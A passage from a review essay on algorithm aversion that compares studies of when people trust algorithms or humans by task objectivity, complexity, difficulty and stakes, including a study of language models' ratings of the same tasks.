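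The second field study has the same limitation, because it had no matching pair of ads for a human adviser. It compared two Facebook ads for algorithmic dating advice, and more people clicked on the one with an added claim than on the neutral one. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a summary of the research, quotes the claim that "using objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose who to date". A human adviser might have gained as much from the same sentence. The ad also attributed the claim to "studies", so it advertised the method's effectiveness as well as its objectivity. In online experiments with recommendations for movies and romantic partners, people also considered the algorithm more reliable after reading that quantitative analysis helps more than intuition.

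Castelo and colleagues recommend such descriptions to companies as a way to get more people to use algorithms. Customers benefit only if the algorithm is better, because describing dating advice differently does not improve the matches.

If their explanation is right, the effect of subjectivity should also have weakened since 2019. Participants at the time had to be told that algorithms could write poetry and recognize emotions. Many people have now seen a chatbot write a poem or respond to a description of a bad day.

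### Whether an answer exists and what it takes to find it

A task is objective if it has a correct answer that people can check, whereas Lee's distinction between mechanical and human skills concerns the ability needed to do the task. The two distinctions often coincide, since people associate objective tasks with logic and subjective ones with emotion. Diagnosing a disease is an exception. A patient either has heart disease or doesn't, and people ranked diagnosis among the three most objective tasks, yet a doctor may need social understanding to notice that a patient is playing down a symptom. Recommending a movie, by contrast, has no correct answer, but a streaming service can do it by processing records of what people watched.

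Boston University lists medical AI among the areas in which researchers have found algorithm aversion. Since diagnosis is a largely objective task, this suggests that the perceived need for human skill matters as well as objectivity. But diagnosis is also a high-stakes task, so this example can't separate the effect of skill from the effect of stakes.

People seem to have ranked the tasks partly by how much human judgment they involve, and not only by whether they have a correct answer. They ranked predicting recidivism (whether an offender will commit another crime) as more subjective than playing the piano or writing a news article, even though a court can later check whether the prediction was right. Driving a truck has no single correct answer, but they ranked it near the objective end. Some of the correlation between objectivity and trust in algorithms may therefore reflect the skill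 effect.

People may distrust a chatbot even on objective tasks. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT* (2025) surveyed university students, who trusted the chatbot most for summarizing, coding and gathering information. Finding references was among the least trusted uses, alongside entertainment. Whether a reference exists is an objective question, but chatbots have often invented references. The survey suggests that known failures can matter more than the type of task, though it measured trust rather than aversion because it did not ask about a human alternative.

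### Products bought for use or for pleasure

Marketing researchers have tested a related distinction between utilitarian and hedonic value. A winter coat has utilitarian value if it keeps out the wind and hedonic value if it feels good to wear. This distinction overlaps with the one between objective and subjective tasks because function is usually easier to measure than pleasure. But buyers can judge the same coat either way, depending on their goal, so researchers can change the goal without changing the product.

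Longoni and Cian (2020), in *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations—or Resist Them*, compared responses to AI and human recommendations in studies with more than 3,000 participants in total. More people chose the products AI recommended when told to consider only functional qualities, while more chose the human's recommendations when told to consider only the experience of using the product. In another study, participants imagined buying a coat and rated how much its qualities mattered to them. Those who cared more about functional qualities such as breathability were more likely to prefer AI's help.

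The belief also affected how people rated food they had eaten. Participants ate identical chocolate cakes after reading that either an AI or a human chocolatier had selected the ingredients. Those who read that an AI had selected them rated the cake as less tasty but healthier.

Longoni and Cian found algorithm appreciation, not just an absence of aversion, for practical goals. *Influence of human versus AI recommenders* reports a weaker pattern across three experiments. Human recommenders influenced people more than AI did for hedonic products, but the two did about equally well for utilitarian ones. Both sets of results support a disadvantage for AI when the goal is pleasure, but only Longoni and Cian's support an advantage for AI when the goal is function.

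The algorithm's advantage also disappeared when people wanted a recommendation that fitted their own unique preferences, and they then favored the human even for practical purposes. This is hard to explain by objectivity alone, because how well shoes fit a particular pair of feet can be measured. The need for personal treatment later became half of the capability-personalization framework.

Longoni and Cian also found that the effect remained when they varied how complex the products' attributes were and how many options people considered. It weakened when they prompted people to consider the opposite of their initial belief, and vanished when AI assisted a human instead of replacing one.

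### Checking answers instead of rating trust

These studies leave open whether people doubt that algorithms can do subjective tasks or simply dislike using them. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* cites evidence for the first possibility from Castelo and colleagues, who found that people's willingness to rely on an algorithm depended more on how well they believed it worked than on discomfort. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) built an economic model of this question and tested it in a preregistered experiment.

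In the model, someone judges an answer after learning who gave it and seeing some evidence of its quality. Aversion, which is positive here when the person favors humans, has two parts:

aversion = w × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (distaste for algorithms − distaste for humans)

The weight w is the share of the judgment that rests on prior beliefs:

w = precision of prior beliefs ÷ (precision of prior beliefs + precision of the evidence)

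Precision is one divided by the variance, so it is high when there is little uncertainty. If the evidence is as precise as the prior beliefs, w is 1/2. If it is nine times as precise, w falls to 1/10, and the first part of the aversion almost disappears. The second part stays the same, because better evidence about an answer doesn't change a dislike of its source. Antoniou assumed that objective questions provide more precise evidence than subjective ones. If so, aversion from beliefs about ability should be larger on subjective questions, while aversion from distaste should be the same on both.

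In March 2025, 349 people in the United Kingdom each judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct, and earned £0.50 for every right judgment. One objective question asked how long a government would need to repay 100 billion at 5% interest by paying 5 billion a year; it would never finish, because the payments cover only the interest. One subjective question asked whether a rent freeze would ease a city's housing crisis. Participants were told that the answers came from academic economists or from AI chatbots, or were told nothing about the source. The answers were the same in all three cases. Antoniou gave each person a score between −5 and +5 by subtracting the number of answers they judged incorrect from the number they judged correct.

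| Questions | Source not given | Economists | Chatbots | Gap (chatbots − economists) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | −1.63 | −0.59 | −0.47 | +0.12 |
| Subjective | +0.33 | +0.94 | +0.68 | −0.26 |

Neither gap is statistically significant, nor is the difference between them (0.39, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to +1.4). Participants responded to the labels, though. On objective questions, naming either source raised the score by more than a point compared with naming none, so chatbots gained as much credibility from the label as economists did. The wording of the label probably didn't hide an aversion to AI either. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) found that people consistently preferred the term "algorithm" to "chatbot", and Antoniou's participants read both.

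The experiment is good evidence against a large aversion but can't exclude a moderate one. The 95% interval for the gap on subjective questions runs from about −0.9 to +0.4. Since the scores had a standard deviation of about 1.9, the lower end corresponds to a Cohen's d of nearly 0.5, slightly more than the effect Logg and colleagues found in the opposite direction. Antoniou also reports statistical equivalence between the two sources, but with any difference below 1.5 points counted as negligible, a generous limit. Antoniou calculated that the study had only a 52% chance of detecting a d of 0.34.

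A bigger problem is that the two sets of questions may not have differed in the intended way. The subjective questions also had correct answers, which Antoniou took from a consensus of at least 70% of academic economists, so they were more uncertain than matters of taste. Participants averaged 3.5 correct judgments out of five on the subjective questions and 2.3 on the objective ones, where flipping a coin would have given 2.5. If people could barely assess the objective answers, those questions did not provide the more precise evidence that the model requires. The lack of moderation is therefore weak evidence about tasks such as recommending a partner.

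The model may explain why this experiment found less aversion than the trust ratings showed. Castelo's participants knew only the task and who would do it, so they had to rely on prior beliefs. Antoniou's participants could read each question and answer, which gives prior beliefs less weight even for subjective questions. In a second part of the experiment, they also rated their trust in humans and algorithms for six tasks like Castelo's. Among participants who saw chatbot answers, the average of those ratings did not significantly predict how many answers they accepted.

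Antoniou did not ask anyone to choose between a human and an algorithm, but suggests that aversion may matter more when people delegate a decision, because they may regret doing so if the result is bad. This is still a hypothesis about delegation, the kind of choice in which Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion.

### Language models' ratings of the same tasks

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson used Castelo's 27 tasks to test AI language models. In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate a human expert and an algorithm on each task, 100 times per model. Every model rated the algorithm lower on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100, and five rated it significantly lower on every task.

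The researchers then compared the models' gaps with those of the original human participants, task by task. For all eight models, the gap tended to be wider on tasks where the human gap was wider. The larger models showed less aversion overall than the smaller ones, but their ratings followed the human pattern across tasks more closely.

Objectivity no longer predicted which source the models preferred once they saw a track record. When the researchers showed the models ten past predictions from each source and asked them to bet on one, the models favored the algorithm on all six tasks. They bet on it in about 70% of trials for recidivism, which people consider subjective, but in only 53% for heart disease, which people consider objective.

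In January 2026 the researchers repeated the ratings with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average gap was now close to zero, and only GPT-5 showed a significant gap, which favored the algorithm. The models still tended to rate human experts higher on subjective and interpretive tasks. Bo and colleagues suggest that newer training text may reflect more favorable public views of AI, though changes in the models' reasoning could also explain the shift. The training text may include the 2019 results, so agreement between the models and Castelo's participants is not an independent replication with people.

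## Complex decisions compared with simple ones

*The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions* (Nagtegaal, 2021) tested whether the complexity of a decision changes how fair people think it is to automate it. It compared simple tasks, such as calculating a travel allowance from a table of rates, with complex ones, such as evaluating an employee's work over the past year. Complexity overlaps with the features that Lee and Castelo studied, because evaluating an employee also seems to need human skill and is partly subjective. But complexity also depends on whether anyone could write rules in advance for deciding every case.

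### An expense allowance and a performance evaluation

Nagtegaal's participants were public employees, who are subject at work to the kinds of decision the study described. The simple decision was setting an employee's daily expense allowance, and the complex one was evaluating an employee's performance. The decision-maker was a manager, an algorithm, or a hybrid of the two.

*La perception des agents publics au sujet de la justice procédurale*, a French-language summary of the study from Université Laval, describes the two experiments. In the first, 109 Dutch employees each judged a simple and a complex decision made by the same type of decision-maker. In the second, which checked whether the results would generalize, 126 British employees judged scenarios with every type of decision-maker. Participants rated the procedural fairness of each scenario and explained their ratings in their own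 words.

Starke and colleagues list the measure as a short seven-point scale based on Lind and Tyler's 1988 work on procedural justice. According to the Laval summary, judgments of procedural justice depend on factors including consistency, accuracy, ethics, lack of bias, representation and the chance to correct a mistake. An algorithm may apply a table of rates consistently but judge a year's work inaccurately.

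The preferred decision-maker changed with the task:

| Decision | What employees judged fairer | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Expense allowance (low complexity) | The algorithm, compared with the manager | Managers are subjective and biased, while computers are more objective |
| Performance evaluation (high complexity) | The manager, alone or with an algorithm, compared with the algorithm alone | Algorithms miss particular circumstances, while managers can use emotional intelligence |

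The algorithm-human gap changed sign, which is a stronger result than a change in its size. Neither a general dislike of computers nor a general faith in them can explain this reversal. The result also goes further than Lee's experiment, in which people objected to algorithms much less on mechanical-skill tasks but did not significantly prefer them.

The samples were small, however. If Nagtegaal divided the Dutch employees equally among the three types of decision-maker, each group had about 36 people. The margin of error for a difference between two groups of that size is nearly half a standard deviation, so the first experiment could reliably detect only large differences. The second experiment was probably more precise because each British employee rated several types of decision-maker, so differences in how generously people rate would largely cancel out. But those employees could also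 see that the scenarios differed in who made the decision, so some may have exaggerated the contrast.

### Why the power to make exceptions can help or hurt

The reversal makes sense if people value discretion in some decisions and distrust it in others. Discretion is the authority to depart from a rule to suit a particular case. The Laval summary gives the example of a customs officer who decides to question a traveler because of body language or inconsistencies in the traveler's story.

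Two employees who each spend two nights in the same city for work should get the same allowance. A manager who gives one of them more has probably made a mistake or done a favor, so discretion mostly creates opportunities for unfairness, and an algorithm that can't make exceptions removes them.

Suppose that one of them missed her annual targets because she spent two months training new colleagues. She will score lower under a formula that counts only targets. Her manager can take the training into account, and most people would consider the evaluation less fair if nobody could. The manager can depart from the rule in both cases, but in the evaluation, doing so lets the decision reflect something the rule left out.

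The reasons participants gave fit this explanation, since they complained about bias in the simple case and about neglected circumstances in the complex one. But the experiments changed the whole task, not just the amount of discretion. A more direct test would keep the performance evaluation and tell half the participants that the manager must follow a fixed scoring sheet. If people prefer managers because of their discretion, that preference should be much weaker in this group.

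The explanation also implies that individual cases can be complex even when the task usually isn't. Setting an expense allowance is usually simple, but it becomes more complex when an employee with a disability needs a more expensive hotel than the table permits. People who are happy for an algorithm to set allowances in general may still object when it refuses that claim. Nagtegaal recommends that managers explore automation for low-complexity practices, but an employer who follows this advice would still need a way to handle exceptions.

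### Where adding an algorithm helped

Accounts of the study differ on when combining a manager with an algorithm helped. Nagtegaal's abstract states that the combination "can increase procedural justice for high complexity practices". Starke and colleagues likewise report that people saw decisions involving both as the fairest in complex situations. The Laval summary instead reports the increase in simple situations, and says only that the combination did no harm in complex ones.

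Nagtegaal's own statement should take precedence, so the better-supported conclusion is that an algorithm "can" make a manager's complex decision seem fairer. That wording is more cautious than the claim about simple decisions, where the abstract states without qualification that procedural justice increases when an algorithm decides.

The Laval account of the simple case may also be right, because whether a hybrid is an improvement depends on what it replaces. If employees think a manager is more biased than an algorithm in setting allowances, a hybrid of the two should look better to them than the manager alone, but it could still look worse than the algorithm alone. In the performance evaluation, replacing the algorithm with a hybrid restores the manager's discretion, while adding an algorithm to the manager's decision may reassure people about bias. Other studies of hybrid decisions have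 had mixed results.

### Technical and normative complexity

According to the Laval summary, an important limit of the study is that Nagtegaal varied complexity as it occurs in practice, without separating its technical and normative parts. Technical complexity comes from the facts and calculations a decision requires, while normative complexity comes from disagreement or uncertainty about what should count.

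The two kinds of complexity can occur separately. Calculating an allowance for a trip through six countries, with partial days and changing exchange rates, is technically complex, but rules may determine every step. Deciding whether to excuse an employee's poor results during a divorce may involve only a few facts, but colleagues can disagree about whether a private matter should affect an evaluation. A performance evaluation usually has both kinds of complexity, so the experiments can't show which one made people prefer a manager.

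What an employer could do about the objection would depend on the reason for it. If people doubt that an algorithm can process enough information, better data and evidence of accuracy might persuade them. But more data would not settle whether the divorce should count, and people may want someone with recognized authority to decide that.

The tasks, like Lee's scenarios, also differ in their stakes and in whether they involve judging a person. The two studies' agreement about performance evaluations therefore can't show that complexity is responsible. The participants were office and customer-service staff, and the Laval summary cautions against applying the results to education, health care or public safety.

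### Counting people in photographs

Research on task difficulty seems to show the opposite. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three preregistered online experiments in which 1,500 participants estimated how many people were in photographs of crowds. As the task became harder, participants relied more on an algorithm relative to other people.

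Each participant saw five easy pictures and five hard ones, with crowds ranging from 15 to 5,000 people. The researchers made each easy picture by enlarging one corner of a hard one, so the two versions showed the same scene with different numbers of people. Participants were less accurate, less confident and slower on the hard pictures, as intended.

Participants made a guess, received advice and guessed again. They were told that the advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct number, whatever the label. As in the study by Logg and colleagues, the outcome was how much weight participants gave the advice.

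The table shows how much more weight people gave the algorithm than the crowd, and how much this advantage grew on hard pictures.

| Experiment | Algorithm's advantage on easy pictures | Increase on hard pictures | 95% interval for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: each person saw one source | 0.108 | 0.036 | 0.004 to 0.068 |
| 2: each person saw both sources | 0.027 (not significant) | 0.038 | 0.002 to 0.074 |
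| 3: half the advice was wrong | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.004 to 0.071 |

The increase is only just statistically significant in each experiment, but the three estimates are almost identical. Their precision-weighted average is 0.037, with a 95% interval from about 0.017 to 0.056, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The effect is small, though. If someone first guesses 1,000 people and the advice is 2,000, an extra weight of 0.037 moves the final guess 37 people closer to the advice. Difficulty mainly made participants rely more on advice from either source. In the first experiment, they gave the crowd's advice about 0.13 more weight on hard pictures than on easy ones, and the algorithm's about 0.17 more.

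Earlier studies disagreed about the effect of difficulty. Bogert and colleagues note that Logg and colleagues found no effect on appreciation of algorithms, while Abeliuk and colleagues (2020) found that people relied less on algorithms as tasks became harder. Bogert and colleagues say they varied difficulty more strongly and precisely than the earlier studies, and controlled for participants' skill and confidence. Using enlarged sections of the same photographs makes their comparison unusually clean, but all three of their experiments used one kind of task.

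The third experiment also shows a risk in relying on algorithms for hard questions, because participants gave the algorithm the most weight on the pictures where they were least able to notice its mistakes. Half of the advice was double the correct number. Participants gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, by about 0.11 when it came from the crowd and over 0.14 when it came from the algorithm. This difference depended strongly on difficulty, and the published coefficients suggest that it roughly vanished on hard pictures. People can see that 40 is wrong for a picture of 20 people, but they may find 4,000 plausible when the picture shows 2,000.

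### Difficult without being complex

Counting 3,000 people in a photograph of a stadium and guessing a stranger's weight are both difficult but not complex. In the counting task, each person counts as one, everyone agrees on what would make an answer correct, and nobody wants the counter to use discretion about whom to include.

Deciding whether to excuse an employee's poor results during a divorce is complex but not necessarily difficult. A manager may know all the relevant facts and decide in a minute, but those facts don't determine what the manager should do.

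Difficulty and complexity can therefore have opposite effects on whether people prefer an algorithm. When a crowd gets larger, people have more reason to doubt their own estimate of its size, and probably everyone else's, but a computer can still count it. An algorithm's ability to apply a rule quickly and consistently is less useful when a decision depends more on circumstances that no rule covers. People can reasonably prefer a computer for counting a stadium crowd and still want a manager to make a decision that has to take a divorce into account.

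Bogert's (2021) doctoral dissertation, *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms*, which includes the photograph experiments, takes a similar distinction from the psychologist Joseph McGrath's classification of group tasks. Some tasks have a correct answer, while others require people to decide what is morally right or preferable, or to resolve conflicting interests. Bogert gives the example of bail, where the public's interest in safety conflicts with the suspect's interest in staying free until proven guilty. A bail decision also requires a difficult prediction about the suspect's behavior, but a better prediction would not settle how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail.

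Bogert and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks with a correct answer, and suggest that people may be less comfortable relying on algorithms for tasks that require negotiation or subjective judgment. Their experiments therefore don't contradict Nagtegaal's.

Other differences between the studies could also explain their results. Nagtegaal asked how fair a decision was, whereas the photograph experiments measured how far people moved toward a piece of advice. The human decision-maker was a manager in her study and a crowd of strangers in the photograph experiments. Participants who estimated the size of crowds also always kept the final say, unlike an employee whose evaluation is fully automated. An experiment would need to vary difficulty and complexity in the same setting to separate these explanations. For example, employees could judge allowances for short and complicated trips,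 and evaluations with few and many facts to consider. If the distinction between difficulty and complexity explains the results, employees should find the algorithm more attractive when a trip is complicated and less attractive when an employee's circumstances are unusual.

### Identifying aircraft under time pressure

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also used a task with a correct answer, but the human adviser was trained. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's by checking the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, did the task. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger, who had done it in 2022.

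After five practice rounds with feedback, participants identified five easier aircraft and then five harder ones. The researchers varied difficulty by allowing either 10 or 7 seconds and by hiding the identifying features partly or completely. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, sometimes wrong, from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. Participants read that the adviser was either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

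The table shows how often people changed their answers.

| Description of the adviser | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Extensively tested and trained | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Still in testing and training | 11.4% | 4.6% |

Neither group distinguished significantly between AI and human advice. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had more training, so they seem to have cared more about evidence of competence than about whether the adviser was human. Kahn and colleagues think military education may be responsible, but the cadets also answered three years later than the public, after ChatGPT had become widely known, and had done much better in the practice rounds (77% correct, against 52% for the public).

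This is only indirect evidence about difficulty. Kahn and colleagues do not report whether the gap between AI and human advice changed from the easier rounds to the harder ones, which is the comparison needed to test the finding from the photographs. The harder rounds always came last, so practice or fatigue could also affect that comparison. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an effect of difficulty in the full public sample of 9,000 adults, but the order of the rounds complicates that result too.

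Kahn and colleagues also looked at mistakes in the easier rounds, where participants could check the features themselves. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which the researchers call algorithm aversion. But this analysis included no human adviser, so participants may have been discounting advice in general. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer.

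The 45% figure also seems to include trials in which the AI and the participant agreed from the start. The paper says the analysis covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and counts 1,592 of them for the public. But 702 people completed five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so only about 1,560 trials should have included any AI advice. If the analysis did include trials that began in agreement, many of the supposed rejections were people keeping an answer that the AI had just confirmed.

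### Comparing AI with working alone

People may also use AI on hard tasks to save effort, not because they prefer it to human help. Studies that compare AI only with working alone can't separate these two motives. The photograph experiments avoid this problem because reading a number takes the same effort whether it comes from an algorithm or a crowd.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) includes an experiment with 592 participants. Some first used AI for easy or difficult versions of simple cognitive tasks, while others worked independently or skipped this stage. Everyone then did two easy tasks with the option of using AI. The researchers asked whether working independently would have been faster and whether it would have taken more mental effort. The paper reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. They may therefore use it even when a task is easy, but this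 is weak evidence of whether they would prefer an algorithm to another person.

In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, human advice influenced people more than AI advice when the advisers were equally reliable, but not in a second study in which their accuracy varied. The researchers suggest that people prefer human advice less when they have explicit information about each source's accuracy. A harder task could have a similar effect if it changes how accurate people expect each adviser to be. Testing this would require asking participants how well they expect the human and the algorithm to do at each level of difficulty.

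## High-stakes decisions compared with low-stakes ones

Experiments have found that higher stakes can shift people's preferences either toward algorithms or away from them. A patient has more reason to want the most accurate reading of a scan when it may show cancer, which would favor an algorithm known to be better than a doctor. But a mistake would also do more harm, so someone who doubts that a computer can handle an unusual case may be less willing to risk relying on one.

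People may also be harder to satisfy about who gets a job than about which song plays next, whether a human or an algorithm decides. Lower ratings of algorithms at high stakes therefore don't by themselves show more aversion. Some of the findings look quite different when ratings of human decision-makers are included.

### A Dutch experiment on media, health and justice

The best-known result in favor of AI comes from *In AI we trust?* (2020), in which Araujo and colleagues asked 958 Dutch adults to judge decisions in media, health and justice. Either an AI or a human expert made each decision, and its impact was either high or low. Each person gave three responses.

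Starke and colleagues report that perceived fairness did not differ significantly between AI and human experts overall, but that participants considered AI fairer for high-impact decisions in health and justice. According to the summary of the results by Klein, Depping and colleagues (2023) in *Application of artificial intelligence*, AI also seemed less risky than human experts in the high-impact scenarios in all three fields, while the low-impact scenarios showed no difference.

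Araujo and colleagues removed 818 responses (28%) that failed a manipulation check, which tests whether participants noticed what the researchers varied. Removing them can introduce bias, because people who misread a scenario about an AI may differ from people who misread one about an expert, and the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. But most results kept their direction and significance when the researchers restored these responses, so the exclusions probably don't explain the findings.

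The experiment varied the field (three), the level of impact (two) and the decision-maker (two), so each of the 12 versions had about 171 of the 2,056 remaining responses if they were spread evenly. The margin of error would then be about 0.2 standard deviations for the gap between the two decision-makers in one field at one level of impact, and about 0.3 for the change in that gap between low and high impact. Finding a clear advantage for AI at high impact but no clear difference at low impact is therefore only suggestive evidence that the stakes changed the gap.

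The same people worried about the risks of automation to society and had mixed opinions about its fairness and usefulness in general, yet they often rated specific decisions by AI as highly as an expert's, or higher. Opposition may therefore be greater in polls about whether computers should make important decisions than in experiments where people judge a specific decision.

### Higher stakes or a final decision

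Klein and colleagues also say that the algorithm made a far-reaching decision directly in the high-impact scenarios, but made a recommendation in the low-impact ones. If that description is right, the experiment varied both how much was at stake and who made the final decision.

Suppose an AI recommends a treatment to a doctor in one scenario and chooses the treatment itself in another. The second decision is more serious partly because nobody reviews it. In the first scenario, the doctor can correct a bad recommendation from either an AI or a human specialist, so participants have less reason to care which of them gave it. This could explain why the low-impact scenarios showed no difference in risk, even if the seriousness of the illness had no effect on people's preferences.

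A cleaner experiment would keep the level of automation constant and change only the consequences. For example, the AI could choose a treatment without review for both a mild rash and a life-threatening infection. Klein and colleagues kept the AI in charge of both high-impact and low-impact hiring decisions and found no significant difference in perceived risk, but they included no human decision-maker for comparison.

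Because stakes were confounded with the AI's authority, the claim that higher stakes made people favor AI is weaker. The problem matters less for the finding that people favored AI in the high-impact scenarios. If the AI had the final say in those scenarios, people had more reason to object to it, yet they still rated it as fairer than an expert in the health and justice scenarios.

### More aversion when mistakes are serious

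Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) found the opposite pattern in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*. Participants chose between a human expert with a 60% success rate and an algorithm with a 70% success rate. The high-stakes scenarios involved driving passengers and assessing medical scans and criminal case files, while the low-stakes ones involved dating, recipes and weather forecasts.

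Participants rejected the algorithm more often when the consequences were serious. They knew that the algorithm was more accurate, and choosing the expert reduced the chance of success by ten percentage points. Filiz and colleagues call this a tragedy of algorithm aversion because people were more likely to give up accuracy when it was most important.

Differences in subjectivity are unlikely to explain this result. Finding someone a date or a recipe seems more subjective than driving or reading a scan, so the findings of Castelo and colleagues would predict more aversion in two of the three trivial scenarios. Familiarity is a more plausible alternative. Most people get weather forecasts based on computer models, and many have used websites that suggest recipes or partners, but few have ridden in a driverless car or received a diagnosis from a computer.

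*Highly automated job interviews* (2019), by Langer, König and Papathanasiou, avoided some of these differences by using only one kind of task. Participants watched an interview conducted by either a virtual character or a person on a video call. The interview was for selecting an employee in the high-stakes version and for training in the low-stakes one. Automation reduced people's acceptance of the interview more when a job depended on it.

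However, the purpose of the interview changed along with the stakes. People may welcome a computer in training because they can practice without embarrassment, but in a selection interview they may want to make a good impression on someone who can respond to them. Applicants also have to talk to a virtual interviewer, unlike software that reads a file. The result therefore doesn't show how people would react if a computer scored their written applications for more and less desirable jobs.

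### The penalty for important decisions applies to humans too

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, studied the importance of decisions in nine surveys, each with 384 to 538 American participants. Each person read 20 to 30 vignettes about decisions by companies. After each one, they used a slider to rate how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate, from −100 to +100.

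The vignettes covered decisions about hiring, paying insurance claims, removing videos from an online platform, choosing advertisements and choosing songs. In a pretest, 1,024 people judged the first two to be the most important and the last two the least. The researchers also varied other details between surveys, such as whether the outcome was good for the person affected.

Martin and Waldman concluded that people see algorithmic decisions as less legitimate when the decisions are more important, a pattern that appeared in every survey. When the vignettes mentioned only the type of decision and the data used, an algorithm's hiring and insurance decisions scored 47 points lower for legitimacy than its choices of advertisements and songs.

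That conclusion is correct, but it does not show that important decisions make people more averse to algorithms. One of the nine surveys described decisions made by humans, and another varied the same details for decisions made by an algorithm. The table compares how much each detail changed the ratings in these two surveys.

| Detail in the vignette | Change when a human decided | Change when an algorithm decided |
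|---|---|---|
| Important instead of unimportant decision | −25.7 | −23.3 |
| Bad instead of good outcome | −12.9 | −15.2 |
| Decision based partly on the day of the week | −31.3 | −32.2 |
| Decision based partly on race | −40.3 | −42.4 |

The last two rows use a decision based partly on the person's online activity as the point of comparison.

The effect of importance on the algorithm-human gap is the difference between the two penalties:

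moderation = −23.3 − (−25.7) = +2.4

Importance therefore lowered the ratings of human decisions by 2.4 points more than those of algorithmic decisions. That difference is tiny on a 200-point scale, and Martin and Waldman give no standard error for it. They also recruited people separately for each of the nine surveys instead of assigning them at random, so small differences between surveys may reflect who took part. Importance seems to have hardly changed the gap between human and algorithmic ratings. Across all the vignettes in these two surveys, the algorithm's average rating was only 3.5 points lower than the human's.

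The wording of the vignettes may also have exaggerated the importance penalty. Algorithms chose advertisements and songs by predicting people's interests, but the insurance algorithm decided which claims to pay by predicting how likely each policyholder was to fight the decision. People could object to that method even for a claim worth a few dollars, because it rewards those who complain, whether or not their claims are valid.

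The penalty also depended heavily on the result. In a survey that added good and bad outcomes, the algorithm's average ratings were:

| Type of decision | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements and songs | 50.2 | −9.3 | 59.5 |
| Hiring and insurance | 23.2 | −3.5 | 26.7 |

When the outcome was good, people rated the important decisions 27 points lower than the unimportant ones. When it was bad, they rated them almost 6 points higher. Martin and Waldman suggest that people expect a computer to get easy decisions right and react badly when it plays songs they dislike. (Their discussion also states that good outcomes add legitimacy only to important decisions, but these averages show a larger benefit for unimportant ones.)

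A bad outcome also meant different things in the two rows. A listener who hears unsuitable songs knows the algorithm has failed, because it is meant to match their taste. But an applicant rejected for a grocery store job may have lost to someone better qualified. The smaller penalty in the second row may therefore show only that people didn't treat every rejection as a mistake.

### Appeals, oversight and errors

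If people worry about important decisions because mistakes have serious consequences, a way to correct mistakes should reassure them. In four of their surveys, Martin and Waldman added one of five safeguards to each vignette. The company either told people that a computer had made the decision, let them appeal to a review board, hired a professional to oversee the system, paid for an annual outside audit, or assessed the system's impact.

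Appeals helped most when the outcome was bad. They raised the average rating of decisions with bad outcomes from −4.1 to 17.9, but of those with good outcomes only from 33.2 to 35.8, which closed about half of the gap between the two. Appeals did not significantly help when the decision was based partly on race, perhaps because people thought such a decision should never have been made.

Human oversight did no better than telling people about the computer. It scored 6.5 points lower than notification in the survey that mentioned neither outcomes nor race, and the difference was not significant in the other three. People may have seen oversight as a formality because the vignettes did not say that the professional hired to oversee the system would look at anyone's case, whereas an appeal means reconsidering a particular decision.

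Safeguards may matter more when the stakes are high. The nine surveys include four pairs whose vignettes varied the same details, except that one survey in each pair also mentioned safeguards. Each survey recruited its participants separately, so any single comparison is uncertain, but the penalty for importance was smaller with safeguards in all four pairs, by 19, 7, 4 and 4 points.

The same two researchers found a clearer benefit from human oversight in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), a vignette study of public policy. People saw algorithmic decisions as more legitimate when humans had a role in governing the system, even when errors were likely. The benefit was greatest for highly important decisions, such as those about parole, policing and health care. People may expect more from oversight when a public authority uses an algorithm than when a company does, though the two studies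 also differed in their scenarios and safeguards.

Waldman and Martin also found that errors reduced the perceived legitimacy of human decisions more than that of algorithmic ones. In the forecasting study by Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, errors reduced support for the model more than for the human, but those participants were choosing whose estimates to bet on. Waldman and Martin's participants judged whether decisions in vignettes were legitimate, and people may hold a human official morally responsible for an error in a way they don't hold a computer. Somebody could therefore blame a judge more than an algorithm for a wrong decision and still refuse to use the algorithm again.

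### University admissions and decisions in Hungary

Other researchers studied only serious decisions. In *Implications of AI (Un-)Fairness in Higher Education Admissions*, Marcinkowski, Kieslich and colleagues surveyed 304 students at a German university in June 2019. The students read how human committees handle admissions to programs with limited places, and how an AI could do it by analyzing all the available data on applicants. They rated both on a scale from 1 to 5.

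| Statement | Human committee | AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The procedure is unbiased" | 2.36 | 4.16 | +1.80 |
| "The selection of applicants is fair" | 2.97 | 3.42 | +0.45 |

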